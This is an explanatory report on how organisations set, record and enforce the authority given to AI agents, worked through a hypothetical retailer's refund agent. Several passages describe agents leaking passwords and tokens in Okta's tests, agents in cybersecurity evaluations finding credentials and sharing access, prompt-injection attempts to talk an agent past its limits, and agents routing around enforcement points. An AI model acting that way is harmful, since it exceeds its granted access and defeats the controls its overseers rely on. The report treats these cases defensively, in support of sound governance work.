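# Infrastructure for deciding how much authority organisations give AI systems

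## What delegated authority is and how its level gets set

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records or moving money, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Large firms already use agents for ordinary work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 human-reviewed, agent-written code changes each week, and the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform. Delegated authority is the set of actions that an organisation permits an agent to take on its behalf, together with the limits and checks on those actions.

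Firms have long relied on more than written permission to keep delegation to people safe. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists other constraints on a trusted employee: professional judgement, supervision, separation of duties, and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation. Software can reproduce some of these constraints. For example, a rule that a second person must sign off a payment can become a rule that an independent component must approve it. But an AI agent has no career to protect, and the organisation cannot assume that it will notice an unusual case and hold back as an experienced clerk would. The organisation therefore has to supply the missing restraint from outside, as Duet concludes in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, written for the World Economic Forum.

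A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month, with a mean refund of $60. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and prepares a payment, which a person then approves or rejects. The retailer is considering letting the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without prior approval, with staff checking a random sample afterwards. For this retailer, a serious error is a refund that goes to the wrong person or breaks the policy.

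### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what an agent is able to do. The refund agent can handle a case from the first message to the payment. Autonomy is how far it works without a person directing it, and here it works alone up to the last step. Authority is what the retailer permits it to do. The agent may prepare any refund but needs someone's approval before paying it. These can change separately. Installing a better model raises the agent's capability without changing its authority. If a manager waives approval for refunds under $20, the agent gains authority even though it is no more capable than before.

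Research on agents supports distinguishing between capability, autonomy and authority. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, follows earlier work by Feng and colleagues in treating autonomy as something designers can choose independently of capability, so a high benchmark score does not show how much user involvement an agent will seek. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) also distinguish authority, which determines the decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which describes how independently it carries them out. They tested whether more autonomy improves results in a simulated supply chain and found only a weak link with cost, which varied with a firm's position. Upstream firms did better with more autonomous agents, while downstream firms did worse.

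A capable agent may rightly hold little authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, describes two deployed systems that operate below their technical ability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and execute a whole repair from a single request, but a person approves the consequential steps because a badly judged repair can corrupt the data pipelines downstream. The other helps engineers who face about 20,000 unstructured oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but it only advises, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record or undo a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down the well. In both cases, the decision depended on whether people could check the output and reverse the action. The paper leaves evaluation of its framework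 across applications to future work, so the two cases document a practice but don't establish that the chosen levels were right.

Conversely, a narrow system can hold wide authority. Hsu and colleagues give card-fraud screening as an example of their highest autonomy tier: a model approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds, with no person involved, but only inside pre-set rules. The ExxonMobil framework fits this case badly. It limits a system's permitted autonomy by its capability, and it puts pattern-recognition models, which is roughly what a fraud screen is, in the lowest class, where a system runs only when a person calls it. The same paper says elsewhere that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tight scope. The fraud example suggests that this looser reading is better, because much of the model's safety comes from the rules around it.

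### Four delegation levels

A delegation level is the amount of authority an agent holds for one kind of action. Four levels cover most of the choices an organisation faces. Two scales published in 2026 divide those choices differently. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published a four-level scale in May, and Zheng and colleagues published the five Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, in July.

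| Delegation level | Division of work | Nearest level in Gartner | Nearest level in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The agent advises and a person acts | 1 (Observe) and 2 (Advise) | A2, and A1 in part |
| Level 2 | The agent acts after a person approves | 3 (Act with Approval) | A3 |
| Level 3 | The agent acts within limits and people audit a random sample | 4 (Act Autonomously) | A3 for reversible actions, otherwise A4 |
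| Level 4 | The agent acts within limits and people see only exceptions and totals | 4 (Act Autonomously) | A4 or A5 |

The refund agent is at Level 2, and the proposal would move it to Level 3 for refunds up to $200. Larger refunds would stay at Level 2.

The two scales number their levels differently, which matters when a supplier advertises a "Level 3 agent". Only on Gartner's scale does such an agent need explicit approval for every action. The more serious difference is that Gartner's scale moves in one step from approving each action to reviewing exceptions, audit logs and aggregated outcomes. The four-level scale splits that step because random audits provide information that exception reports cannot. Staff who check a few hundred randomly chosen refunds will find errors that no customer complained about, and can estimate how common such errors are among all refunds. Exceptions and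 totals reveal only failures that trigger an alarm or visibly distort a sum. A retailer that moves from Level 3 to Level 4 on the four-level scale therefore saves labour but loses its best way to detect errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

A3 is also ambiguous, since it covers both an agent that waits for approval and one that proceeds without it because its action can be reversed or other safeguards limit the harm. If the retailer regarded refunds as reversible, its agent would be at A3 both before and after the proposed change, and an auditor who read "A3" could not tell whether anyone approves the payments. This ambiguity falls within the range, A1 to A3, where Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to sit.

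### Why a level belongs to a kind of action

The refund agent also reads order histories, answers questions about deliveries and might one day update customers' bank details. A single level for the whole agent would be too strict for reading order histories or too lax for changing bank details. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) describes a fictional bank's assistant that retrieves account information and prepares payments freely but needs the client's approval to make each payment. The paper's method classifies each action separately, and a mixed workflow keeps separate conditions for its parts.

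In practice, organisations also seem to vary an AI system's authority with the stakes of the task. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study of software organisations, describes one that uses autonomous agents to reverse-engineer old software while people keep firm control of high-stakes architectural decisions. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), which examines language models that manage computing infrastructure, cites a security system that handles lower-risk threats automatically and sends higher-risk ones to experts. Calling that system "autonomous" would be uninformative because its authority depends on the level of risk.

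A level of authority applies to a deployment rather than to a model. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same model can run a read-only assistant or an agent with permission to change operational records. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach their claims about reliability to a deployment: a particular model version with particular tools, credentials, settings and operating environment, and an accountable owner. A supplier's test results can count as evidence about the refund agent, but a level set for another customer's installation can't be carried over, because the agent there may have had different tools and a different refund policy.

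Setting a level for each action separately can miss permissions that are harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose the refund agent may change the bank account on a customer's file and may also pay small refunds to whatever account is there. A thief who can persuade the agent to do both gets the money, though each step looked minor when someone approved it. Cuneo and colleagues therefore require the deployment decision to cover the whole set of permitted actions, including their sequence and combined exposure. So the retailer needs to set a level for each kind of action and then check what the actions can do together.

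### Calibrated authority

Authority is calibrated when it matches what the current evidence, the limits in force and the consequences of error justify. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines the related term "trust calibration" as matching the trust placed in a delegate to its true underlying capabilities. That definition is not enough for setting authority. Nobody observes true capability directly; an organisation has only evidence about it, which may be thin or out of date. Even a well-founded belief that an agent is right 99% of the time does not settle what it should be allowed to do, because one mistake in a hundred is tolerable for small refunds but not for pump controls.

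The word "current" also matters, because test results can stop applying when conditions change. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owners evaluated it under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the old results are still genuine and the agent hasn't changed, but the results no longer apply. The agent's authority should then shrink, so that it can only take smaller positions, trade with human approval or give advice. New evidence can later restore its authority. In this account, authority rises and falls beneath an authority ceiling, which is the most that a responsible person allows however good the agent's record is. Shajari has tested the mechanism only in a simulated trading setting.

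*The autonomy dial*, Arun's opinion article for business readers, proposes judging the consequences of an error by asking how bad a mistake would be for each action and how easily someone could reverse it. In Arun's view, actions that are both grave and hard to reverse need human authorisation, while minor actions that are easy to reverse are the best candidates for autonomy. Refunds fall in between, since a single one is small but money sent to a stranger rarely comes back. For actions like these, Arun recommends narrow permissions and checks before the action. Reversing a mistake may also not repair the harm, since a customer who waited three weeks for money that went elsewhere may not return.

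An organisation can give an AI system too much authority or too little. Duet describes two AI agents, Mona and Luna, that the startup Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café and a San Francisco shop as experiments. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match its own menu, and Luna struggled to align prices with demand. The agents' boundaries were deliberately loose, but the experiments show what too much authority ordinarily looks like, which is a series of plausible actions that nobody was in a position to stop. The harm from too little authority is harder to see. Gartner warns that heavy restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and push staff into building their own agents without the organisation's knowledge. It also predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents,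 but its announcement gives no data to support the figure.

A rough sum shows how the two errors trade off for the retailer. Suppose that an approver spends two minutes on each refund and costs $30 an hour, and count all 10,000 requests as paid refunds within the $200 limit. Approval then takes about 333 hours and costs $10,000 a month. If each serious error loses the whole refund, $60 on average, approval pays for itself only when it prevents at least 167 errors a month:

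$10,000 ÷ $60 ≈ 167 errors, or about 1.7% of 10,000 refunds.

If the agent makes serious errors in 0.2% of cases, the retailer is spending $10,000 to prevent $1,200 of losses. At a 5% error rate, dropping approval would let through about $30,000 of bad refunds.

The calculation makes approval look better than it is by assuming that approvers catch every mistake, and it makes Level 3 look better than it is by ignoring the cost of audits and lost customers. It also leaves out the case that should worry the retailer most, a software fault or a fraudster's trick that repeats hundreds of times before anyone notices. Limits cap the exposure in that case, meaning the most the retailer can lose before it notices the problem and stops the agent. With exposure capped, the choice between levels depends mainly on the agent's error rate, which the retailer does not yet know. To measure it at Level 2,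 someone has to record what the agent proposed, because approvers remove some of the mistakes before they appear in the results. The useful figure is the raw success rate, which is how often the agent is right before anyone corrects it.

### The working loop

Calibration is therefore a repeated sequence of steps. An organisation writes down what the agent may do, enforces it, records what happens, checks the results, weighs the evidence and revises the permission. The initial permission should be modest. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued joint guidance on agents in May with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the guidance advises starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy.

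The first step produces a grant, a written record of what the agent may do, its limits, who is responsible for it and when the permission ends. For the refund agent, the grant would state the $200 limit and name the manager who answers for the results. The second step implements the grant in software, because a document can't block an action. The agent needs its own identity so that the payment system can tell it apart from staff and other agents. Its requests must also pass through an enforcement point, a component outside the agent's control that allows or blocks each action. The second step should also include spending limits and ways to reverse payments and halt the agent quickly.

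The third step is to record each refund in a trace that links the customer's request, the agent's steps, any approval and the payment that left the account. Cuneo and colleagues insist on the link to the payment because an agent's statement that it sent one does not prove that the bank executed it. Checking can happen before a refund, when a person or an automated reviewer (a separate model or classifier) examines the proposal, or afterwards, when staff compare an audit sample with the right answers. Only a random sample supports an estimate for all refunds, and the fifth step is to work out how large that sample must be for the retailer to trust a low error rate. A month without incidents is weak evidence on its own because, as Cuneo and colleagues observe, an absence of incidents is informative only if the organisation's detection could have revealed failures.

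The level of authority can later be revised, with different procedures for lowering and raising it. A protective cut can take effect at once, while Cuneo and colleagues require a new decision for any expansion. Zheng and colleagues describe changes in both directions for their data-repair system. It could begin by advising, move to supervised action as the means of reversing its work mature, and move back if conditions change, all without a fresh assessment of its capability. Withdrawing authority over refunds has to apply to those already in a queue as well as future ones. Some of the evidence for revision will come from outside the retailer, through incident reports from other firms, independent auditors, insurers and regulators, who may see faults that its own staff have missed or have reasons to overlook.

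## Who grants authority and how the grant is written down

A grant records a decision to let an agent do something, so that others can enforce the decision and later challenge it. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that current practice buries such decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. An engineer at the retailer could then raise the refund limit from $200 to $500 by editing a configuration file, without any manager's agreement.

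### A template for the grant

The World Economic Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026) contains a template called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation completes one profile for each deployment of an agent in a particular workflow, so the retailer would need a second profile to use the same agent for warranty claims. The profile has seven sections, lettered A to G.

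Section A covers scope, meaning what the agent is for, which tasks lie outside its job, when it must hand a case to a person, and who owns it. Section B covers context, meaning the workflow, users, connected systems, kinds of data and legal jurisdictions. Section C covers authority. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and lists the "consequential events", which have a significant legal, financial, safety or similar effect. Each consequential event needs a checkpoint and an approver.

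Section D covers controls and is complete only when every limit in Section C has a technical enforcement point, so a reviewer can ask which component enforces any limit in the profile. Section E holds the evidence the agent needs for release and the thresholds for any later expansion. Section F is a running log of monitoring, incidents and changes. Section G holds the owners' approvals, the frequency of review and the events that trigger a fresh authorisation. The Forum does not say that authority lapses when an owner misses a review. A fixed end date is safer, because the agent then loses its authority if everyone forgets about the grant.

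The organisation fills in the profile over three phases, with a gate at the end of each. In the first phase, "system design and assessment", the people who build the agent and the people who will use it draft Sections A to E and classify the risk. They pass the gate when both the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and the accountable risk owner approve the draft. In the second phase, "prepare and deploy", engineers build the controls, test the agent in a sandbox that mirrors live conditions but prevents irreversible actions, and rehearse stopping it. The second gate requires working controls, test results that meet the thresholds, live monitoring and recorded approvals.

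The last phase, "monitor and improve", and its gate apply for as long as the agent is in use. Owners must hold reviews on schedule and log every material change, and they may not expand the agent's authority without new evidence and new approvals. The refund agent already works at Level 2, so moving it to Level 3 would be an expansion under this gate.

### Who holds which decision

The Forum wants a named owner for each of five decisions. The table shows who would own each decision in the Forum's model and at the retailer.

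| Decision | Holder in the Forum's model | Holder at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Define the agent's role and scope | Deployment owner | Head of customer service |
| Grant and expand authority | Risk owner, on the evidence | Finance controller |
| Assess and accept the risk | Risk owner, with compliance and legal staff | Finance controller |
| Supervise consequential events | Human supervisors and an on-call operations owner | Refund team leader |
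| Approve material changes | Risk staff and the deployment owner | Finance controller and head of customer service |

The finance controller appears so often because the head of customer service has an interest in the outcome. Dropping approval would save customer service $10,000 a month, while the losses from bad refunds might fall on another department's budget. Even an honest manager could favour expansion through small choices that each look reasonable, such as whether to count a late refund as an error, which weeks to include, and whether to set aside a batch of odd cases from a sale. Someone who gains nothing from the saving should make those choices before seeing the results.

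The Forum's division of work only partly achieves this. The risk owner must sign, but the team adopting the agent leads on the evaluation plan and the tests, with help from developers and subject experts. The risk owner therefore judges evidence selected by a team with a stake in the result. At the retailer, the finance controller's staff should define what counts as a serious error and draw the audit sample themselves. The two managers will sometimes disagree about the verdict, so the Forum advises organisations to work out an escalation path.

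The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says that organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

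IMDA illustrates how a firm might divide the work. Leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and probe for weaknesses, and users report problems. Here too, the builders test their own work. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's company examples, comes closer to separating the two roles. It uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports, and a technology risk team helps assess the application while a different group builds and monitors it. But IMDA describes the risk team as advising on controls, which gives it less authority than the power to refuse a deployment would.

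IMDA also offers a rule of thumb that people should not give an agent permissions they do not hold themselves. Under this rule, a manager who can't change customers' bank details can't let an agent change them. The World Economic Forum applies a similar rule to chains of agents, so that when one agent calls another, the second may do only what both agents' grants allow. These rules limit the kinds of action an agent may take better than they limit the volume. A team leader who may approve a $200 refund has probably never approved 10,000 of them in a month, so the grant needs a limit on the total as well.

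### Whether to use an agent, and what to forbid

Before anyone writes a grant, Arora and colleagues would have the team complete an Agency Justification Record, which explains why a simpler system will not do. A task is a strong candidate for an agent when it meets most of six criteria:

- nobody can reliably fix the steps or their order in advance;
- the work depends on unstructured material such as free text;
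- it requires actions across several systems;
- people can check progress before harm occurs;
- the team can bound the risk;
- the agent should beat the existing method by a margin that the team states beforehand.

Their worked example, a hospital discharge agent, meets all six. Its promised benefit is a cut of at least 20% in delays and medication-reconciliation errors over 90 patient episodes. A proposed code-review agent fails four, and a simpler system built around a prompted language model replaces it.

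The refund agent is a less clear case than either. Customers' messages are unstructured and the work crosses several systems, but the steps hardly vary. A fixed workflow might be enough, with a language model reading the message and ordinary code doing everything else. Its limits would be easier to write and enforce. Arora and colleagues also list features that rule out an agent regardless of its other merits, including irreversible or high-stakes actions. This rule is best read as covering only what the agent may do alone, because it would otherwise seem to exclude their own hospital example, in which a clinician must sign every discharge.

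If the team goes ahead, it writes an Agentic Delegation Policy. The policy covers the agent's purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination with people and other agents, assurance, and evolution (what must happen when the model or its tools change). The purpose and memory sections improve on the Forum's profile. The purpose section must include stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, because leaving them out in effect allows the agent to keep retrying a failed payment. The memory section sets out what the agent may remember, about whom and for how long.

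The policy has three tiers of authority: actions the agent may take alone, actions it may propose, and actions it may never take. The second tier matches Level 2 on the four-level scale. The first combines Levels 3 and 4, so a team using the policy would still have to state whether anyone audits a random sample of the actions the agent takes alone. The list of forbidden actions is a useful addition because the levels describe only how the agent handles permitted work.

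### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal version of the grant. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking:

Dₜ(Kₜ) = { a ∈ Aₜ : σₜ(a) ∧ εₜ(a) ∧ πₜ(a) ∧ ιₜ(a) }

Here t is the moment of decision, Aₜ is the set of actions open to the agent at that moment, and a is one of those actions. Kₜ is the written specification, which covers the meaning of the task, the admissible evidence, the permitted method and the institution's authority. The colon means "such that" and ∧ means "and". The four Greek letters are predicates, conditions that are either true or false of an action:

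- σ (sigma) is true if the action does what the task means.
- ε (epsilon) is true if it rests on admissible evidence.
- π (pi) is true if it follows the permitted method.
- ι (iota) is true if the agent has the institution's authority for it.

Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the boundary it asks, and outside it escalates the case or does nothing.

Suppose a customer wants $60 back for a kettle that arrived broken. σ holds if the customer bought the kettle and will receive the money. ε holds if the agent used the live order record and the refund policy now in force. π holds if the agent first checked for an earlier refund and then used the approved payment tool. ι holds if the amount is no more than $200 and the grant has not expired. If all four hold, the agent pays. If the agent relied on last year's policy, ε fails and the refund falls outside the envelope, even if this year's policy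 would also have allowed the payment.

Software can check the $200 limit exactly, but whether a message really describes a broken kettle is a matter of judgement. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a probabilistic form:

Dₜ^α(Kₜ) = { a ∈ Aₜ : Prₜ[σₜ(a) ∧ εₜ(a) ∧ πₜ(a) ∧ ιₜ(a) | hₜ, Kₜ] ≥ α(R(a)) }

Prₜ is the probability that all four conditions hold, given the history of the case (hₜ) and the specification (Kₜ). R(a) is the severity score of action a, and α (alpha) is the confidence required at that severity. The required confidence never falls as severity rises.

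Armesto and Kolb leave the choice of α open, but the retailer could derive one from its costs. Approving a refund costs $1 of staff time. Let R be the refund in dollars and p the probability that all four conditions hold. Paying without approval then loses (1 − p) × R on average, and skipping approval makes sense when that is no more than $1:

p ≥ 1 − 1/R, which is 98.3% for a $60 refund and 99.4% for a $180 refund.

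If software verifies π and ι, while σ holds with a probability of 99% and ε with 99.5%, then all four hold with a probability between 98.5% and 99%, depending on how often σ and ε fail together. The agent may pay the $60 refund, but it must ask before paying a $180 refund on equally good evidence, even though both are under the $200 limit. This calculation, like the earlier one, assumes that approvers catch every mistake and that a mistake loses the whole refund.

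The value of p is hard to estimate reliably. An agent's stated confidence is poor evidence for it, so the retailer would have to estimate it from past cases that people have checked. Armesto and Kolb warn that such measures can be miscalibrated or gamed. It is therefore better to write as many conditions as possible in a form that software can check exactly.

Armesto and Kolb add a predicate that checks the whole sequence of actions, to catch those that are harmful only in combination. It covers cumulative risk, the order of the steps, and separation of duties, such as a rule that whoever drafts a payment may not also approve it. Four refunds of $190 against one $760 order would each pass the $200 test, but a limit on the total per order would stop them.

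### Promises outside the grant

Customers never see the grant of authority that an organisation gives an AI system. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes actual authority (what the principal has given the agent) from apparent authority (what an outsider reasonably believes the agent has). The consultancy Thoughtworks warns that apparent authority can bind a firm to acts it never authorised.

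Suppose the refund agent tells a customer in a chat that a $450 refund is on its way. The payment system blocks the transfer because it exceeds the limit, but the customer now has a written promise from the retailer and may be entitled to rely on it. A payment limit therefore doesn't restrict what the agent can commit the firm to, so the grant also has to cover what the agent tells people.

For the same reason, Thoughtworks treats an agent's title, branding and disclaimers as legal decisions. A supplier would assume that a "VP of Procurement" has more authority than a "Junior Clerk", even if both agents had identical technical limits. Thoughtworks claims that the doctrine applies to AI agents just as it does to people, but it cites no case or statute and is promoting its own framework for the problem. The World Economic Forum is more cautious and notes that AI agents lack clear legal status.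 The retailer can address the risk without resolving the legal question by presenting the agent as an assistant with limited powers and telling customers that no refund is agreed until the payment system confirms it.

### Agents without a grant

A grant protects an organisation only from agents the organisation knows about. Staff can now build agents with simple tools, and useful ones spread among colleagues. The World Economic Forum would leave small local experiments alone, but would require a profile once an agent connects to enterprise systems, works across teams or takes a consequential action. The collected profiles can form the organisation's inventory of agents.

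The inventory matters most when something goes wrong. The Forum points out that many agents in one firm may run on the same model, so a single flaw can affect all of them. Without the inventory, nobody can say which agents to stop or whom to call. Each entry therefore needs at least the agent's owner, model and permissions, and the date its grant ends.

Some unregistered agents come with purchased software. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system, so that an unregistered agent has no credentials of its own. An employee can still lend an agent a personal login, and the system will then record the agent's actions as the employee's. Employees are less tempted to do this when they can register low-risk agents quickly, and MSD has a light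 review route for such agents. A slow process would encourage people to build agents in secret, a problem Gartner warns about.

### Do grants become paperwork?

A firm with 40 agents would have 280 profile sections to keep current. Armesto and Kolb concede that requiring too much specification can make a system unusable or shift the work to reviewers, and the Forum suggests matching the detail to the risk. It is worse if people complete a grant and then ignore it, so that the document sets a limit of $200 while the payment system allows $2,000. A fair test of a limit is whether the firm can translate it into running code. Thoughtworks goes further and claims that legal constraints do not exist if a firm cannot translate them, which is too strong because code cannot accept a risk or answer for a loss.

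According to IMDA, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 has a payroll agent that passes this test. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential listing the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the caps on expenses and the ceiling for the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The same credential therefore grants the authority and sets the limits the hardware enforces, and it covers only that month's run. However, Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, and the published case does not say how many errors the hardware blocked or missed.

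Even less evidence supports the templates themselves. The Forum drew on workshops and interviews for its profile, which it calls an "early contribution", and presents no results from an organisation that has used it. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and have not yet validated their documents on real systems. Armesto and Kolb report no empirical evaluation.

Organisations have used individual ingredients, mostly in the company cases that IMDA collected. The software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent resolves about 60% of them without an engineer, acts on 30% only after an engineer approves, and does not act on the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the case shows that a firm can run such a scheme, but not whether the scheme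 prevents mistakes. The classification is also questionable, because it places access requests in the lowest-risk tier as fully reversible, although withdrawing someone's access does not undo what they have already read.

### The refund agent's Level 3 grant

The retailer's grant could fit on one page. It follows the order of the Forum's profile and includes the forbidden actions and stop condition that Arora and colleagues recommend.

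| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Decide and pay refunds on online orders. Warranty claims and compensation are out of scope. |
| Context | Domestic customers. The agent uses the customer's message, the live order record and the refund policy in force. |
| May do alone | Pay up to $200, once per order, to the original payment method. |
| Must ask first | Refunds above $200, a second refund on an order, or any case where the agent cannot match the customer to the order. |
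| May never do | Change bank details, pay a new account, or promise money before the payment system confirms the refund. |
| Totals and stop condition | At most $30,000 a day, against an average of about $20,000. After two failed payment attempts, a person takes over the case. |
| Controls | The payment system rejects any payment outside these limits, and the agent cannot edit them. |
| Evidence | Raw success rate at Level 2, on cases that the finance controller's staff picked at random, against a threshold they set beforehand. |
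| Monitoring | A trace of every refund, and a weekly audit sample drawn by the same staff. |
| Owners | The head of customer service answers for results. The finance controller accepts the risk. The refund team leader supervises and may suspend the agent at once. |
| Duration | 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027. The agent returns to Level 2 on expiry, or earlier if the model, tools or refund policy change, until both managers sign again. |

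Software can enforce the payment limits exactly. The ban on promises is harder to enforce, because the agent can phrase a promise in countless ways. The retailer could have the payment system send the confirmation message, and let the agent mention amounts only in fixed wording until that message has gone out.

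## Agent identity and enforced permissions

The grant's $200 limit protects the retailer only if something stops the agent from issuing larger refunds. An engineer could write the limit into the agent's prompt, the instructions the model receives before each task, or program the payment system to reject larger amounts. The prompt makes an oversized refund less likely, but the payment system blocks it even if the agent attempts one.

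### Why an instruction is not a permission

A language model reads its instructions and the customer's message as one stretch of text, so a cleverly worded message can compete with the instructions. Suppose the model resists 99.9% of attempts to talk it past the limit. A fraudster who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A payment system that compares the amount with $200 gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the message.

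Instructions don't protect passwords and access keys any better. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes several months of tests by the identity company Okta on agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source platform. One agent, asked only to complete a form for a fictitious business, typed its entire store of passwords and keys into a visible field. Another refused to reveal a secret token in a chat, then posted a screenshot that showed it. A third handed over a token, then warned that someone should cancel it. The article gives no failure rates, and Okta sells the controls it recommends, so the tests show that agents can leak secrets but not how often. Withholding keys from agents is still a sound remedy, because they can't reveal keys they never held.

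### Why the agent needs its own identity

Connecting an agent through an employee's account is quick, because the account already has access to the systems the employee uses. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the practice as common and warns that it creates gaps in accountability. If an agent pays a refund through a clerk's login, the log records the clerk's name, even if the clerk was away at the time. FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that such a log can't show whether the agent completed its task in an unexpected way.

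A shared login would also mix the agent's refunds with the clerk's in the retailer's records, so nobody could calculate the agent's raw success rate. The agent would inherit everything the clerk can reach, perhaps including customers' bank details, which the grant forbids it to change.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, offers a rule for choosing an agent's identity. An agent that does a job for the business runs under its own identity, with permissions for that job. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries the person's identity too, so the logs show both. The agent may do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

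The refund agent works for the retailer across all customers, so under Thakker's rule it runs as itself. Attaching the customer's identity to each request is still useful, because the retailer can use it to limit which orders the agent may touch. The right to pay can come from the grant alone, because the "only what both may do" rule would be too strict when no customer may pay out a refund.

### One refund from request to payment

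Suppose the Level 3 grant is in force and a customer asks for a $60 refund for a broken kettle. When the retailer's computing platform starts the agent, it checks which program is running and gives that program a cryptographic identity. This stops an unregistered program from posing as the refund agent, but it does not reveal whether a customer's message has misled the agent. An identity can also become outdated. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If the retailer installs a new model under the old identity, the payment system won't detect the change unless the identity includes the model version.

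The agent next presents its identity to an authorisation server, which issues a credential for this case. The credential names the agent, the customer and the order, allows one refund of up to $60, works only with the payment system and expires after five minutes. Someone who stole it could trigger at most one $60 refund on that order, whereas a stolen permanent key to the payment system could trigger up to $30,000 of refunds a day, even with the grant's daily cap in force.

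Short credential lifetimes are easy to undermine. Many systems also issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new credentials when old ones expire. Thakker points out in Help Net Security that a refresh token stored beside the agent is effectively a long-lived secret. Expiry also does not stop an agent that an attacker has already manipulated from misusing the credential during the five minutes it is valid.

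The agent then requests the payment. A policy decision point, a component that applies the organisation's rules, receives the request and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person". It checks the amount, earlier refunds on the order, the destination account and whether the grant is still in force. This catches a request that carries a genuine credential but breaks a rule, such as a second refund on the same order. The check can still fail if it relies on incorrect facts. For example, if it takes the number of earlier refunds from the agent's message, a mistaken agent can pass by reporting zero. The policy decision point should read that number from the order system instead.

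An enforcement point inside the payment system carries out the decision, releasing the money only if the decision is "allow" and the amount, order and account match those it covered. Without that comparison, the agent could obtain approval for one payment and submit another. The enforcement point fails if the agent can bypass it, for example through an old administrative interface that still accepts a permanent key. Agents do find such routes. Biometric Update reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, they discovered working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. A narrow credential for the refund agent therefore offers little protection if the agent can read a broader one in a configuration file.

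Finally, the payment system returns a result, which goes into the trace. Sometimes the connection times out before a result arrives, and the agent can't tell whether the customer has the money. If it tries again, the customer may receive $120. The usual safeguard is to give the refund a fixed identifier so that the payment system recognises a repeat. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, warn that this works less well with agents, which may respond to a timeout by splitting the payment or using another tool, so that the new request no longer matches the old one. The retailer can prevent much of this problem by having the order system, rather than the agent, assign one identifier per order.

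These components also implement the delegation level. At Level 2, the policy decision point allows a payment only when it finds a recorded approval. Moving to Level 3 removes that condition for refunds of up to $200 without changing the agent or its prompt. Thakker recommends a similar separation for agents that alter computing infrastructure, with one permission to propose a change and another to apply it.

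### Techniques for identity and permission

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people or programs to it. NIST's *Enhancing Identity and Access Management* calls it the predominant model and credits NIST with creating it. The retailer could define a "refund handler" role that may read orders and issue refunds. Roles are easy to understand and review, but they set permissions for a whole job rather than for a particular payment. They also tend to accumulate permissions, and an agent may use a forgotten one that a busy clerk would never have tried.

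Attribute-based access control instead tests facts about each request. The retailer's rule for a refund without approval might read:

Allow if agent = refund agent ∧ amount ≤ $200 ∧ earlier refunds = 0 ∧ account = original payment method ∧ date ≤ 30 April 2027

This reproduces most of the grant's payment limits directly. However, every attribute needs a reliable source, and someone has to update the rule when the policy changes. A sensible arrangement uses a role to decide which systems the agent can reach and attributes to decide whether to allow each payment.

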